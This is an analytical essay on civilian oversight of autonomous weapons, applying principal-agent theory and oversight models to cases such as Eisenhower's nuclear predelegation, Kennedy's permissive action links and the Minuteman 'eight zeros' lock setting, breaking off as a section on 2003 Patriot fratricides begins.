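# Civilian Oversight of Autonomous Weapons: How Delegation Can Outrun What Leaders Intend

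## Delegation, hidden information and autonomy in weapons

Civilian oversight of autonomous weapons is the body of laws, orders, reviews and reports through which elected leaders and their appointees try to keep control of weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human help. Democracies have always had to rely on officers who know more about war than the politicians who send them to it. They now also rely on software for part of the work of choosing targets. Most of those politicians could not read the software, and secrecy rules often bar them from publicly discussing the programmes that use it.

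In the United States the main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. (The department has also used the secondary title Department of War since an executive order of September 2025.) The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role and hardly at all by their technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is a missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot has chosen. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People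 in the field often speak instead of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. None of these labels fits a *target-recommendation system*, which is not a weapon but software that proposes people or places to strike and leaves the decision to attack to a human.

American policy bans none of these. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and for some weapons three senior Pentagon officials must approve formal development and later fielding, when units receive the weapon. The government deliberately left "appropriate" loose, explaining in a 2018 paper that the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. So somebody has to judge, case by case, how much a machine may do alone. Who makes that judgment, and whether their superiors learn of it, are questions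 about delegation.

### Principals, agents and the chain between them

Economists developed a theory of delegation in the 1960s, and political scientists adopted it in the 1970s. In this theory, a *principal* gives a task to an *agent* but remains answerable for the result. Usually the two have somewhat different aims and the agent knows more than the principal, an imbalance in knowledge that economists call *information asymmetry*. Delegation would pose little difficulty if their aims were identical, or if the principal could see everything the agent saw and did.

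Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, a study of the US Air Force and its civilian leaders, illustrates the problems of delegation with a homeowner who hires an electrician. Before hiring him, she cannot verify how good he is, so she may choose the wrong man. This is a problem of hidden information, and economists call the result adverse selection. Once he starts, she cannot tell whether he is skimping on the wiring or recommending unnecessary repairs. This is hidden action, which produces moral hazard. Both problems arise in the military. Nobody can fully rehearse a war, so civilians judge readiness indirectly, from exercises and weapons purchases. The Air Force, the Navy and the Coast Guard all run search-and-rescue missions, and each has a reason to exaggerate its skill at them. With an autonomous weapon, the hidden information might be a contractor's knowledge that its recognition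 software performs badly in snow, and the hidden action might be a unit's decision to loosen a setting in the field.

McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that a principal loses by delegating only if the agent can act without asking first, the two have a conflict of interest, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. The agent's expertise weakens that check, because the principal hired the agent for knowledge the principal lacks. The purpose of an autonomous weapon is to act without asking first, so whether the principal loses by delegating to it depends on whether aims diverge and whether anyone can check afterwards.

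Many of these relationships lie between a citizen and a missile. Voters elect a legislature and a president. The legislature authorises and funds weapons, and the president commands the forces. The defence secretary turns the president's wishes into policy, a commander turns that policy into rules for a particular operation, and an operator switches the weapon on. A contractor wrote the software and often maintains it. Almost everyone between the voters and the machine is an agent to somebody above and a principal to somebody below. Benvenisti and Cohen (2014), in *War is Governance*, observe that the people along this chain also have different time horizons. A president thinks about the peace that will follow, an army commander about the war as a whole, and a soldier about surviving the present assault.

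The American military answers to both the president and Congress. Scholars of civil-military relations, notably Deborah Avant, have generally held that officers gain freedom when the two disagree, because they can play one off against the other. Harnly tested this idea on three disputes and found that it does not reliably hold. Between 2013 and 2016, the Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft and the Obama administration agreed, but Congress blocked the plan. In another dispute, the Air Force wanted to keep control of space operations, but a separate Space Force was created. In one instance, the Air Force even preferred less latitude. These disputes were public, however, with open hearings, and members of Congress knew what the Air Force was proposing. They have no such opportunity to intervene over a setting inside a classified weapon.

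The machine at the end of the chain operates under settings such as a confidence threshold, a permitted zone, a time limit and a list of target types. Unlike an officer, it has no desire for promotion or fear of a court martial, and nobody can punish it. For that reason, "agent" here means a person or an organisation, although computer scientists also use the word for software. In *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus used both meanings. He argued that disputes over the definition of autonomy distracted from the real question of how much authority to delegate, which he compared with what a country should ask before sending eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds into battle with rifles. He also noted that a robot's behaviour depends on the combination of its makeup, surroundings and task. A simple scripted program may do worse than a calculating one when it meets something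 its designer never foresaw.

The comparison with young soldiers is good up to a point, but a nineteen-year-old can refuse an order, talk to a chaplain, or call a reporter when he gets home, and a software threshold cannot. Replacing soldiers with software removes their motives, but it also removes witnesses, which matters a great deal for oversight.

### Working and shirking

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied the theory to generals in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). Samuel Huntington had argued in 1957 that civilian control rests on the professionalism of officers, who will keep out of politics if they are given a sphere of their own. *Agency Theory*, an essay on what Feaver's book offers to African democracies, raises the worry that this argument is circular, because Huntington defined professionalism partly as readiness to obey civilians and then used it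 to explain why officers obey. Feaver wanted a more tangible explanation. In his account, civilians choose how closely to watch officers. Officers then choose whether to do as civilians wish, after weighing how likely civilians are to find out if they don't and how likely they are to act on it.

In Feaver's terms, an officer who does what civilians want is "working", and one who does not is "shirking". A shirking officer need not be idle and may be energetically pursuing a goal that civilians did not set. Civilians' wishes cover how a thing is done as well as the result, and they include a wish to control which decisions are left to officers. That wish for control matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. A commander who quietly loosens a target threshold may win the battle that the president told him to win. But if that decision was not his to make, he has shirked by Feaver's definition,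 even if everything turns out well.

In this account, officers care about honour, which inclines them to obey. They also prefer policies that do not waste their lives and that give them overwhelming strength on the battlefield, and they like civilians to leave them alone. Civilians can write narrower orders, choose officers carefully, promise lighter supervision in return for good behaviour, listen to the press and think tanks, send inspectors, or take the job away. Close monitoring is costly, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* concludes from Feaver's model that the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be.

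Most writers on principals and agents assume that agents caught disobeying are automatically punished. Feaver rightly dropped that assumption. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber 2012) compares two episodes in which the insubordination was hardly in doubt. General Douglas MacArthur defied Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. General Colin Powell scuttled Bill Clinton's plan to let gay men and women serve openly, but stayed in his post until his term ended.

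Civilians have ordered some very foolish things, and a general who stalls a disastrous order might save thousands of lives. Feaver still argues that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong". Officers may advise against an order as strenuously as they like, but they should then carry it out faithfully, since the republic would be "better served even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking". A decent argument for this is that voters can remove a politician who blunders, but not a general who has privately decided that he knows better.

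The argument that civilians have a right to be wrong is persuasive when a civilian has given a lawful order and understood it. It is little help with unlawful orders, which officers have a duty to refuse. It also depends on a civilian having made a decision, and a defence secretary who never heard that a weapon had a confidence threshold has made no decision about it. The officer who sets the threshold is deciding something the secretary did not, so he is neither working nor shirking in any clear sense. Whether his number matches what the secretary would have picked depends on how alike the two of them think.

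### Two thresholds for one weapon

A small calculation shows how far apart two reasonable people can be. Suppose a weapon assigns each contact a probability that it is hostile, and fires when that figure passes a threshold. Count a missed target as one unit of harm. The leader regards a wrongful strike as 9 times as bad. If a contact is hostile with probability *p*, firing carries an expected cost of 9 × (1 − *p*) and holding fire an expected cost of *p*. Firing is the cheaper course only when *p* is above 90 per cent. The commander, whose own troops will have to face whatever gets away, regards a wrongful strike as 3 times as bad as a miss. The same sum then gives 75 per cent. (For any ratio *k*, the threshold is *k* divided by *k* + 1.)

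Suppose that 200 of 1,000 contacts each have a 75 to 90 per cent chance of being hostile, with an average of 82 per cent. The leader wants the weapon to leave these 200 alone, but the commander wants it to fire. Firing on all of them would hit 164 hostile targets and produce 36 wrongful strikes, while holding fire would let the 164 go.

| | Fire on all 200 | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Cost as the leader counts it | 36 × 9 = 324 | 164 |
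| Cost as the commander counts it | 36 × 3 = 108 | 164 |

By the looser setting the commander gains 56 units and the leader loses 160. Nobody in this story is malicious or even careless.

If the leader threatens a penalty, its size multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 56 to deter the commander. The penalty must therefore exceed 112 units if the chance is 50 per cent, and 560 if it is 10 per cent. Feaver's point about punishment raises the required penalty further, because a leader who detects half of all violations but punishes only one in five of those has, in effect, a 10 per cent chance. Penalties can't rise indefinitely to make up for poor detection, because the loss of a career limits how much an officer can be penalised.

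Training and military law could also close the gap by changing how the commander weighs a wrongful strike against a miss. If he came to regard a wrongful strike as more than about 4.6 times as bad as a miss (164 divided by 36), he would prefer holding back to firing on the whole band, and no threat would be necessary. Alternatively, the leader could pay for better monitoring, which on these figures would be worth up to 160 units.

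The leader will have trouble detecting the commander's setting from wrongful strikes, because some also occur at the leader's own setting. Suppose another 500 contacts score above 90 per cent, with an average of 95. Striking them produces 25 wrongful strikes, which the leader has in effect accepted. Under the commander's setting the total is 61. The leader cannot tell from a report of one wrongful strike whether it was one of those 25, and the total is little help to a leader who has no idea how many to expect. To catch the commander, the leader needs a log of the score at the moment of firing and somebody who can interpret it.

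The score may also be wrong. If the contacts that the software rates at 90 per cent are hostile only 82 per cent of the time, the leader's own setting permits attacks on contacts that the leader wanted to spare. This can happen even when everyone shares the same aims, the commander passes on the order faithfully, the operator follows it, and the machine runs at the correct setting. A theory about conflicting motives offers little here beyond the advice to test the software and to use testers who have no stake in the result.

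### Patrols, alarms and secrecy

The example treats the chance of detection as a given, but in practice it depends on how leaders get their information. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves through hearings, audits and inspections, while in "fire alarm" oversight they wait until someone complains.

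Legislators have good reasons to wait for complaints. Doing so takes little effort, a complaint shows that the matter is important to somebody, and a legislator who fixes it can take the credit. McCubbins later went further and argued that legislators need not master the technical details of policy. They need only enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests, and staff, interest groups and private citizens can help them get it. If he is right, the complexity of weapons software should not much trouble a senator, who can leave the details to others and wait for complaints.

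*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a split among scholars over whether legislators can control the experts to whom they delegate. Some assumed that experts would systematically use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and concluded that delegation amounted to abdication. Others saw how much oversight took place and assumed it was enough. Both assumptions are too sweeping. Oversight that relies on people raising alarms depends on who is able to raise one and whether anyone believes them.

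*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) collects several warnings about whether overseers can trust complaints and will listen to them. People complain when an official denies them a benefit but not when he grants one they did not deserve, so complaints are a biased sample. Complainants with extreme views raise the alarm so often that the boss stops listening. In elections, the setting Cameron and Gordon model, a rival candidate's alarm is useful only if voters can check it with almost no effort, because otherwise the accused will call it a fake. Similar problems arise after a wrongful strike. The survivors have every reason to protest, the enemy has every reason to exaggerate, and the unit that fired holds the log that would settle the matter. Meanwhile, people inside the military who object to missed targets have no trouble getting a hearing.

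Outsiders can complain about an ordinary agency's plans because the law requires the agency to disclose them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, agencies must announce that they are considering a new rule, invite comments and address the evidence they receive. McCubbins treats these duties as the mechanism behind "fire-alarm" oversight, in which outsiders alert legislators to problems. But the act exempts military functions from its rule-making procedure, and a classified weapons programme does not announce its plans to outsiders.

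*And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) shows how such conditions affect oversight of the intelligence agencies. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon that "intelligence is a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch almost everything else the government does. He contrasted it with the Walter Reed military hospital, where *Washington Post* reporters had exposed poor conditions. Congress falls back on whistleblowers, whom the agencies treat harshly, and on leaks, like the one that led *The New York Times* to reveal in 2005 that the National Security Agency was monitoring international calls without warrants.

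The remaining option is patrols, which secrecy also hampers. Senator Mike DeWine remarked that agencies answer legislators' questions, "but you have to ask the right questions". Mary Sturtevant, then on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in 1992 that the committee was especially reliant on "information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". The passage appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013). Overseers who depend on agencies for information will not find much of what those agencies hide.

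Complexity weakens oversight at the same point, because overseers need knowledge to ask the right questions. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, found that only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Graham told her that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while Foreign Affairs held 104. Zegart admits that hearings are a crude measure, since the count misses cases where an agency drops a bad idea for fear of a hearing.

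This applies only partly to weapons. Typically a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have had military experience, and manufacturers lobby for expensive aircraft in public, so rivals and critics can join the debate. Congress therefore probably supervises fighter jets better than it supervises spy satellites. The software inside a classified weapon is more like the satellite, but it is also opaque, so even a member with full clearance may examine it and learn nothing. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has called this combination of secret programmes and opaque software a "double black box".

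In the worked example, a leader might have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the looser setting if reporters, lawyers and rival manufacturers can all examine the weapon. If the programme is classified and the threshold is hidden in a configuration file, the chance might fall to 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but the drop would make the penalty needed to deter the same commander five times as large.

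### The laws of war as an outside alarm

Classification has one major limit, because the people a weapon hits know that something has hit them. Benvenisti and Cohen base a theory of the laws of war on roughly this fact.

Benvenisti and Cohen ask why enemies who are trying to destroy each other would agree on rules for doing so. Their answer is that governments wanted help controlling their own armies. In wartime the usual domestic controls tend to fail, because the fighting is far away, civilians at home lack the expertise to judge what they hear, and soldiers in danger may protect themselves at the expense of civilians on the other side. Benvenisti and Cohen think the traditional explanations, morality and the fear of retaliation, each explain only part of the agreement. Soldiers and officials with national interests in mind dominated the drafting, which does not look much like a moral crusade.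 The fear of retaliation weakens as a war nears its end, when the losing side has nothing left to protect and the winning side has little left to fear.

International rules give outsiders a common standard for complaints about a military's conduct. Enemy soldiers and civilians, neutral states and the International Committee of the Red Cross all see things that headquarters does not, and leaders can use their complaints to control their own forces. A treaty also strengthens a government's position against a politically powerful army at home, and the prospect of enforcement by third parties may deter violations by soldiers who would ignore an order.

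The theory predicts that states with strong armies, which expect to invade and occupy foreign territory, will care more about the laws of war than weak states do. It also predicts that the law will have less influence in a fight for survival, when government and army want the same thing. Benvenisti and Cohen find support in the nineteenth century, when the stronger European powers pressed for a clear law of occupation and the weaker ones were reluctant. They also cite data showing that low-ranking soldiers committed most of the violations in wars between 1900 and 1991.

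Generals helped write these rules, which fits awkwardly with the theory, because people do not usually help write rules to restrain themselves. Benvenisti and Cohen could reply that generals are also principals, with soldiers of their own to restrain, and they quote the Russian jurist Fedor Martens on the great captains who had to curb "the inflamed passions of their soldiers". That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since nearly anyone who drafts a rule is somebody's principal.

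Benvenisti and Cohen suggest that modern armies have lost interest in developing the law further partly because technology now lets them monitor their soldiers so well. An autonomous weapon that logs every engagement could make that monitoring more complete, but only for a principal who can obtain and understand the log. Survivors can testify that a house burned with a family inside, but they have no way of knowing that the software rated the house at 82 per cent when a leader had wanted 90.

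### Drift, open delegation and chosen ignorance

Suppose that an inquiry finds the weapon in the example with its threshold set at 75 per cent. The number alone does not show whether anything went wrong, or what. Perhaps the commander lowered the threshold and told no one. Practice has then departed from what the leader intended without the leader approving or noticing the change, which is *drift*. Perhaps the leader read the commander's case for the looser setting and signed it. That is open delegation, and anyone who dislikes the result can object to the leader, who is at least accountable to voters. Or perhaps the leader had the chance to ask, but guessed the answer and preferred not to hear it.

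This last possibility, chosen ignorance, must be defined carefully because no leader can look into everything. By McCubbins and Schwartz's reasoning, not looking is often sensible because somebody will speak up if something is wrong. That reasoning excuses a leader only while people are able to speak up. A leader who knows that secrecy has silenced the people likely to complain, and who could reasonably send an inspector but doesn't, has chosen not to know.

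Some of this is to be expected, because a leader who does not ask gets the military benefit of the looser setting and can later be sincerely shocked. Benvenisti and Cohen argue that governments like the laws of war to be specific about how soldiers must behave but vague about what follows when they do not, which leaves the governments themselves a way to avoid the consequences. Legislatures do something similar. Zegart found that the House had kept term limits on its intelligence committee for decades, despite repeated advice that they drained it of expertise. She blames electoral incentives more than executive secrecy, since time spent on secret programmes wins a member few votes.

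The differences show up in the records, if investigators can get access to them. In cases of drift, the log usually doesn't match the order, and the leader corrects the setting on learning of it. Delegation leaves a signed authorization. Chosen ignorance leaves very little evidence, perhaps a briefing that the leader declined or a reporting requirement that lapsed without objection. After a scandal, leaders have a strong reason to blame drift and officers have a strong reason to claim they were given the authority, so a document from before the event is better evidence than testimony from either.

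Even a famous case can be hard to classify. In 1982, during Israel's first Lebanon war, Prime Minister Menachem Begin learned from an American envoy that the Israeli army had just invaded Beirut. Benvenisti and Cohen use the episode to show how little a civilian government may know about its own forces. In their account, the defence minister and the chief of staff defied Begin's clear orders and kept the invasion from him. But the defence minister was himself a civilian, whose formal job was to control the army on the government's behalf, and Israelis argued for years about how much Begin had known.

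## Nuclear weapons: advance launch authority and electronic locks, 1957 to 1977

President Dwight Eisenhower's delegation of nuclear authority is easier to classify than the invasion of Beirut because he put it in writing and researchers have since obtained most of the papers. He worried that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut his communications before he could order a reply. The former missile officer Bruce Blair recounts in *Mad Fiction* (2014) that secret American studies concluded a small number of weapons could do both. Eisenhower therefore gave certain commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, which is known as *predelegation*.

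President Eisenhower began authorising commanders to use nuclear weapons in advance in the mid-1950s, starting with the air defence of the United States. He issued a broader authorisation on 22 May 1957, and officials in the State Department and the Pentagon spent the next two and a half years turning it into instructions commanders could follow. Burr (2001) published those instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* for the National Security Archive, a non-profit group that collects declassified documents. Recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

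How much a commander could do depended on what the enemy was attacking. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the rules in September 1964. The National Security Archive later obtained his summary, which contained these main provisions:

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or submarines are about to fire missiles at it | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
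| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad, and the president is out of reach or defeat is imminent | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States, and the president is out of reach | The head of Strategic Air Command orders an attack on the Soviet Union |

Unless he was firing at bombers or submarines, the commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command". His authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president. The rules for forces abroad still left commanders wide discretion because, as Burr points out, the rules hardly distinguished nuclear from conventional attacks. The American commander in Europe could use nuclear weapons first if the Warsaw Pact overwhelmed American troops in West Germany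 using only conventional weapons.

Eisenhower knew that giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons was dangerous, and he spent much of 1958 and 1959 on the wording of the instructions. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and that December he insisted that nobody pass it down, even to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. Only six or seven of them were to read the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

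These precautions all applied before a weapon was used. An early draft, the *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* of February 1957, required a commander to report any use to the president immediately, but by then the weapon would have gone off. Eisenhower relied on his choice of officers and on a shared understanding with them. That was a reasonable way to manage half a dozen generals and admirals he trusted, but it was much less useful to a successor who had taken no part in his conversations with them.

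### What Kennedy inherited

On 30 January 1961, ten days after John F. Kennedy took office, Bundy sent him a memorandum on "Policies previously approved in NSC [National Security Council] which need review", according to the Office of the Historian's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination*. Bundy warned that a subordinate commander facing a substantial military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Eric Schlosser quoted the warning in the *New Yorker* in 2014, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reprints in *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’*.

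Bundy's sentence sounds more alarming than the instructions, which barred a commander in Europe from attacking Soviet territory on his own unless the United States was also under attack. But even a four-star general is a "subordinate", and the limit would have had little effect unless Moscow also chose to keep the war small. American plans gave Moscow no reason to do so, since the first general nuclear war plan, drawn up in 1960, called for massive use of nuclear weapons at the outset.

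It is harder to establish whether the authority also spread further down than Eisenhower allowed. The pseudonymous blogger George Washington (2017) reports that Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, said in a 2017 interview that many field commanders had the power to start a nuclear war. If Ellsberg was right, this was drift in the strict sense, because Eisenhower had expressly forbidden it. The released papers contain the prohibition but cannot show whether the commanders obeyed it.

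Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the arrangement. Blair writes that Kennedy neither revoked the old letters nor signed new ones because he worried about his standing at the Pentagon if he overruled a revered general such as Eisenhower. Blair cites no document for this motive, though the outcome fits the National Security Archive's finding that Kennedy "tacitly reaffirmed" the instructions. Kennedy had received the warning, so he left the authority in place by choice rather than through drift. It remained ambiguous, but General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with the White House.

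President Lyndon Johnson hid from voters the launch authority he had delegated to his commanders. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. That March, he had approved instructions that were essentially the same as Eisenhower's. On 22 September, Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson let the denial stand. Historians published hints in the early 1980s. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided the first documentary proof, 25 years after Johnson's death.

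### Locks for the weapons in Europe

Kennedy did not much trust written orders. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to repeat an instruction that crews must not fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy without his permission. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, thought this unnecessary. History News Network recounts that Nitze banged the table and protested, "surely these fellows are thoroughly indoctrinated not to fire". Kennedy told him, "let's do it again, Paul", and a new message went to the NATO commander within the hour.

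He had already ordered a stronger check. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he had asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over the nuclear weapons held by NATO, according to documents that OpEdNews reproduces. On 6 June 1962 he signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying "permissive links" (later called permissive action links) for those weapons. The memorandum included a technical attachment by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

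Wiesner described several kinds of hardware. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the bomb needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells would be kept in safes that could self-destruct. The Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front, would get none of this hardware because no suitable lock existed yet.

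Wiesner identified four purposes a lock might serve: to stop a deranged individual, to satisfy the legal requirement of American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle, and to defeat an organised group that had seized the weapon. He expected the available hardware to be "probably decisive" against a deranged individual and to deter the troops. It could not defeat an organised group that had time to work on the weapon. Stopping such a group would require a weapon that wrecked itself when someone tampered with the lock.

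Kennedy chose the broadest of five options. It covered the weapons of American and allied forces, including those in Britain and on carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and expected it to finish in August 1964. It took longer, even though the government gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963 (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*). In a 1964 letter to Bundy, the Department of Defense was still setting installation requirements for 1966.

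The Joint Chiefs had seen no need for these measures. A 1961 State Department memo summarized their position as "all is well with the atomic stockpile program", according to an article by Schlosser that Common Dreams (2014) reposted. Officers feared that a device to make weapons safer would also make them less reliable. Wiesner replied that the lock was too simple to affect the weapon, but he conceded the more serious point that the weapon would not work if the unlocking number failed to arrive from headquarters.

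He also described a way around the difficulty. Any level of command could hold the combinations, and in an emergency the American officer guarding the weapons could have them. The weapons would then be just as ready for use, and as open to misuse, as they were without locks. Kennedy's order provided for the locks but did not specify who would hold the combinations.

### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver described the "always/never" dilemma of nuclear control. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise, but a measure that helps with one tends to hurt the other. Giving commanders launch authority in advance makes retaliation more certain if Washington is destroyed, but it also lets more people start a war by mistake. A lock whose code stays in Washington has the opposite effects.

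Safeguards against unauthorised launch vary considerably in how much they increase the risk that a valid order will not be carried out. Suppose that a launch officer would fail to carry out a valid order once in 100 times, and would fire without an order once in 10,000. If the system requires two officers to act together, and they behave independently, the chance of a failed launch roughly doubles to 2 per cent, while the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in 100 million. That is an excellent trade-off, but it depends on the officers' independence. Two officers provide little more protection than one if they are friends who have talked each other into launching, or if they both believe the same forged message.

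Requiring a code from outside stops the two friends from launching on their own, but it also means that a single break in communications can disable every missile at once. Strategic Air Command kept a flying command post, Looking Glass, to send the launch order if its headquarters were lost. Blair served in the unit in the early 1970s and writes that nobody had much confidence that the aircraft would survive or that its transmissions would reach far enough. An officer therefore had reason to fear that outside codes would leave his missiles in their silos.

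Soviet leaders, by contrast, refused to delegate launch authority in advance because doing so conflicted with their habit of control from the top. Instead, they dug deep bunkers and built what Blair calls a "dead hand," which automated retaliation rather than entrusting it to a general. A proposed American ban on AI launch decisions is meant to prevent this kind of arrangement.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order of June 1962 applied to weapons in NATO commands. It did not cover the Minuteman missiles, the core of the land-based force, which entered service in the American interior that autumn. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still deferring a decision about locks for them until it had a feasibility study, according to its memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman*. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told Blair in January 2004 that he had personally made sure the Minuteman force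 got its locks.

Blair, a Minuteman launch officer until 1974, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the missiles' locks to eight zeros, and that his crew's checklist required them to make sure no other digit had been entered by mistake. McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when he learned of this, and asked who had authorised it.

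The story spread, and the House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Air Force about it. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force also said that launching takes two separate steps, enabling the missile and then commanding it to fire, and that the launch centres do not store the codes.

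Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The edition in force in June 1973 states that the eight code wheels on the enabling panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. Its launch checklist includes turning a switch beside the wheels but has no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition adds the step "insert unlock code". Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 explains that the command had decided to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres and install panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order.

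This evidence is hard to reconcile with the impression that the Air Force gave Congress. The denial might be literally true if the zeros were only a resting position for the wheels (the 1978 manual gives one too, a repeated "P7") and the real enabling code sat inside the equipment. But the crew would still have had everything it needed to enable the missiles. The evidence is weaker for the 1960s. Blair says that no earlier manual in the series, back to 1962, mentions unlock codes. The Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014) quotes Schlosser as saying that more than one source told him all Minuteman sites shared a code.

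Launching took two people, and other crews in the squadron could veto a launch by a single crew. But these safeguards against a rogue officer depended on people following the rules, and Blair says that crews routinely broke the rule requiring two alert officers by sleeping on duty. Strategic Air Command planned to cut its crews by about a third, as Nuclear Companion describes, and to officially allow one officer to sleep during a 24-hour shift. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* dates the new shifts at one base to July 1977. With one officer asleep, the command needed hardware to stop the other from launching alone. Blair had urged the Air Force for years to activate the locks, but the official history attributes their activation to the plan for smaller crews.

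On McNamara's account, this was drift that lasted into the terms of several of his successors. But Blair cites no order from McNamara requiring outside codes for Minuteman, and the one document from the time shows the Pentagon undecided. McNamara may have ordered the locks later, or he may have approved the hardware and assumed the rest. Either way, nobody in his office seems to have found out what number was on the panel. Nuclear planners did resist civilian inspection. According to Blair, they kept even senior civilians from examining the book of war options the president would use in an emergency, until Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, insisted. Weinberger's success suggests that his predecessors could have pressed harder.

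### From missile locks to targeting software

A written order depends on the officer wanting to obey it or fearing the consequences of disobeying. Neither is reliable in someone who is deranged, and the threat of court martial loses its force once a nuclear war has begun. A lock works whatever the officer's motives. In terms of the earlier example of the commander and the looser threshold, a leader who can make a violation impossible no longer needs to detect it or find a large enough penalty.

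Some of this also applies to weapons that choose their own targets. Engineers could lock the confidence threshold so that a commander could not lower it without a code from a higher authority, and they could lock the weapon's other settings the same way. A leader who cared about these limits would have good reason to want them built into hardware or signed software as well as written in a memorandum.

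A nuclear lock, however, ensures only that someone with authority has released the weapon, and planners have usually picked the target long before. An autonomous weapon selects its target after release, and an unlock code cannot correct software that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Predelegation is a better comparison for that problem, because Eisenhower also had to say in advance what would justify an attack when nobody could reach him. He used phrases such as "major assault", and he could send Gates to talk to the commanders about the spirit of the instructions. A programmer has to turn such a phrase into measurements, and the software cannot apply any part of the meaning they leave out.

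Crews also have more reason to work around a lock on a weapon they use often. They would need a nuclear code only in a nuclear war, yet they still found the locks inconvenient. Blair writes that when crews loaded bombs onto bombers on alert, they set the bombs' own locks to zero and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit. A unit that launched armed drones several times a day, with an enemy jamming its radios, would have a much stronger case for keeping the codes at hand. Its superiors would probably agree, as Wiesner had expected superiors to do in an emergency.

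Someone also has to check the setting, which an inspector could have done for a Minuteman crew in 1970 by reading eight digits off a panel. Today's command network is much harder to inspect. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said that he had not lost contact with his nuclear forces once in 27 months, but that he could not "effectively explain" why the system worked so well, because earlier generations had built it with so many different pathways. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes the remark and notes that a predecessor had expressed a similar view.

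## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003: automatic fire and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system has been able to shoot down aircraft and missiles without a human order since the Army fielded it in January 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Both times the screens showed an incoming missile, and the people supervising the system had about a minute at most to find the mistake.

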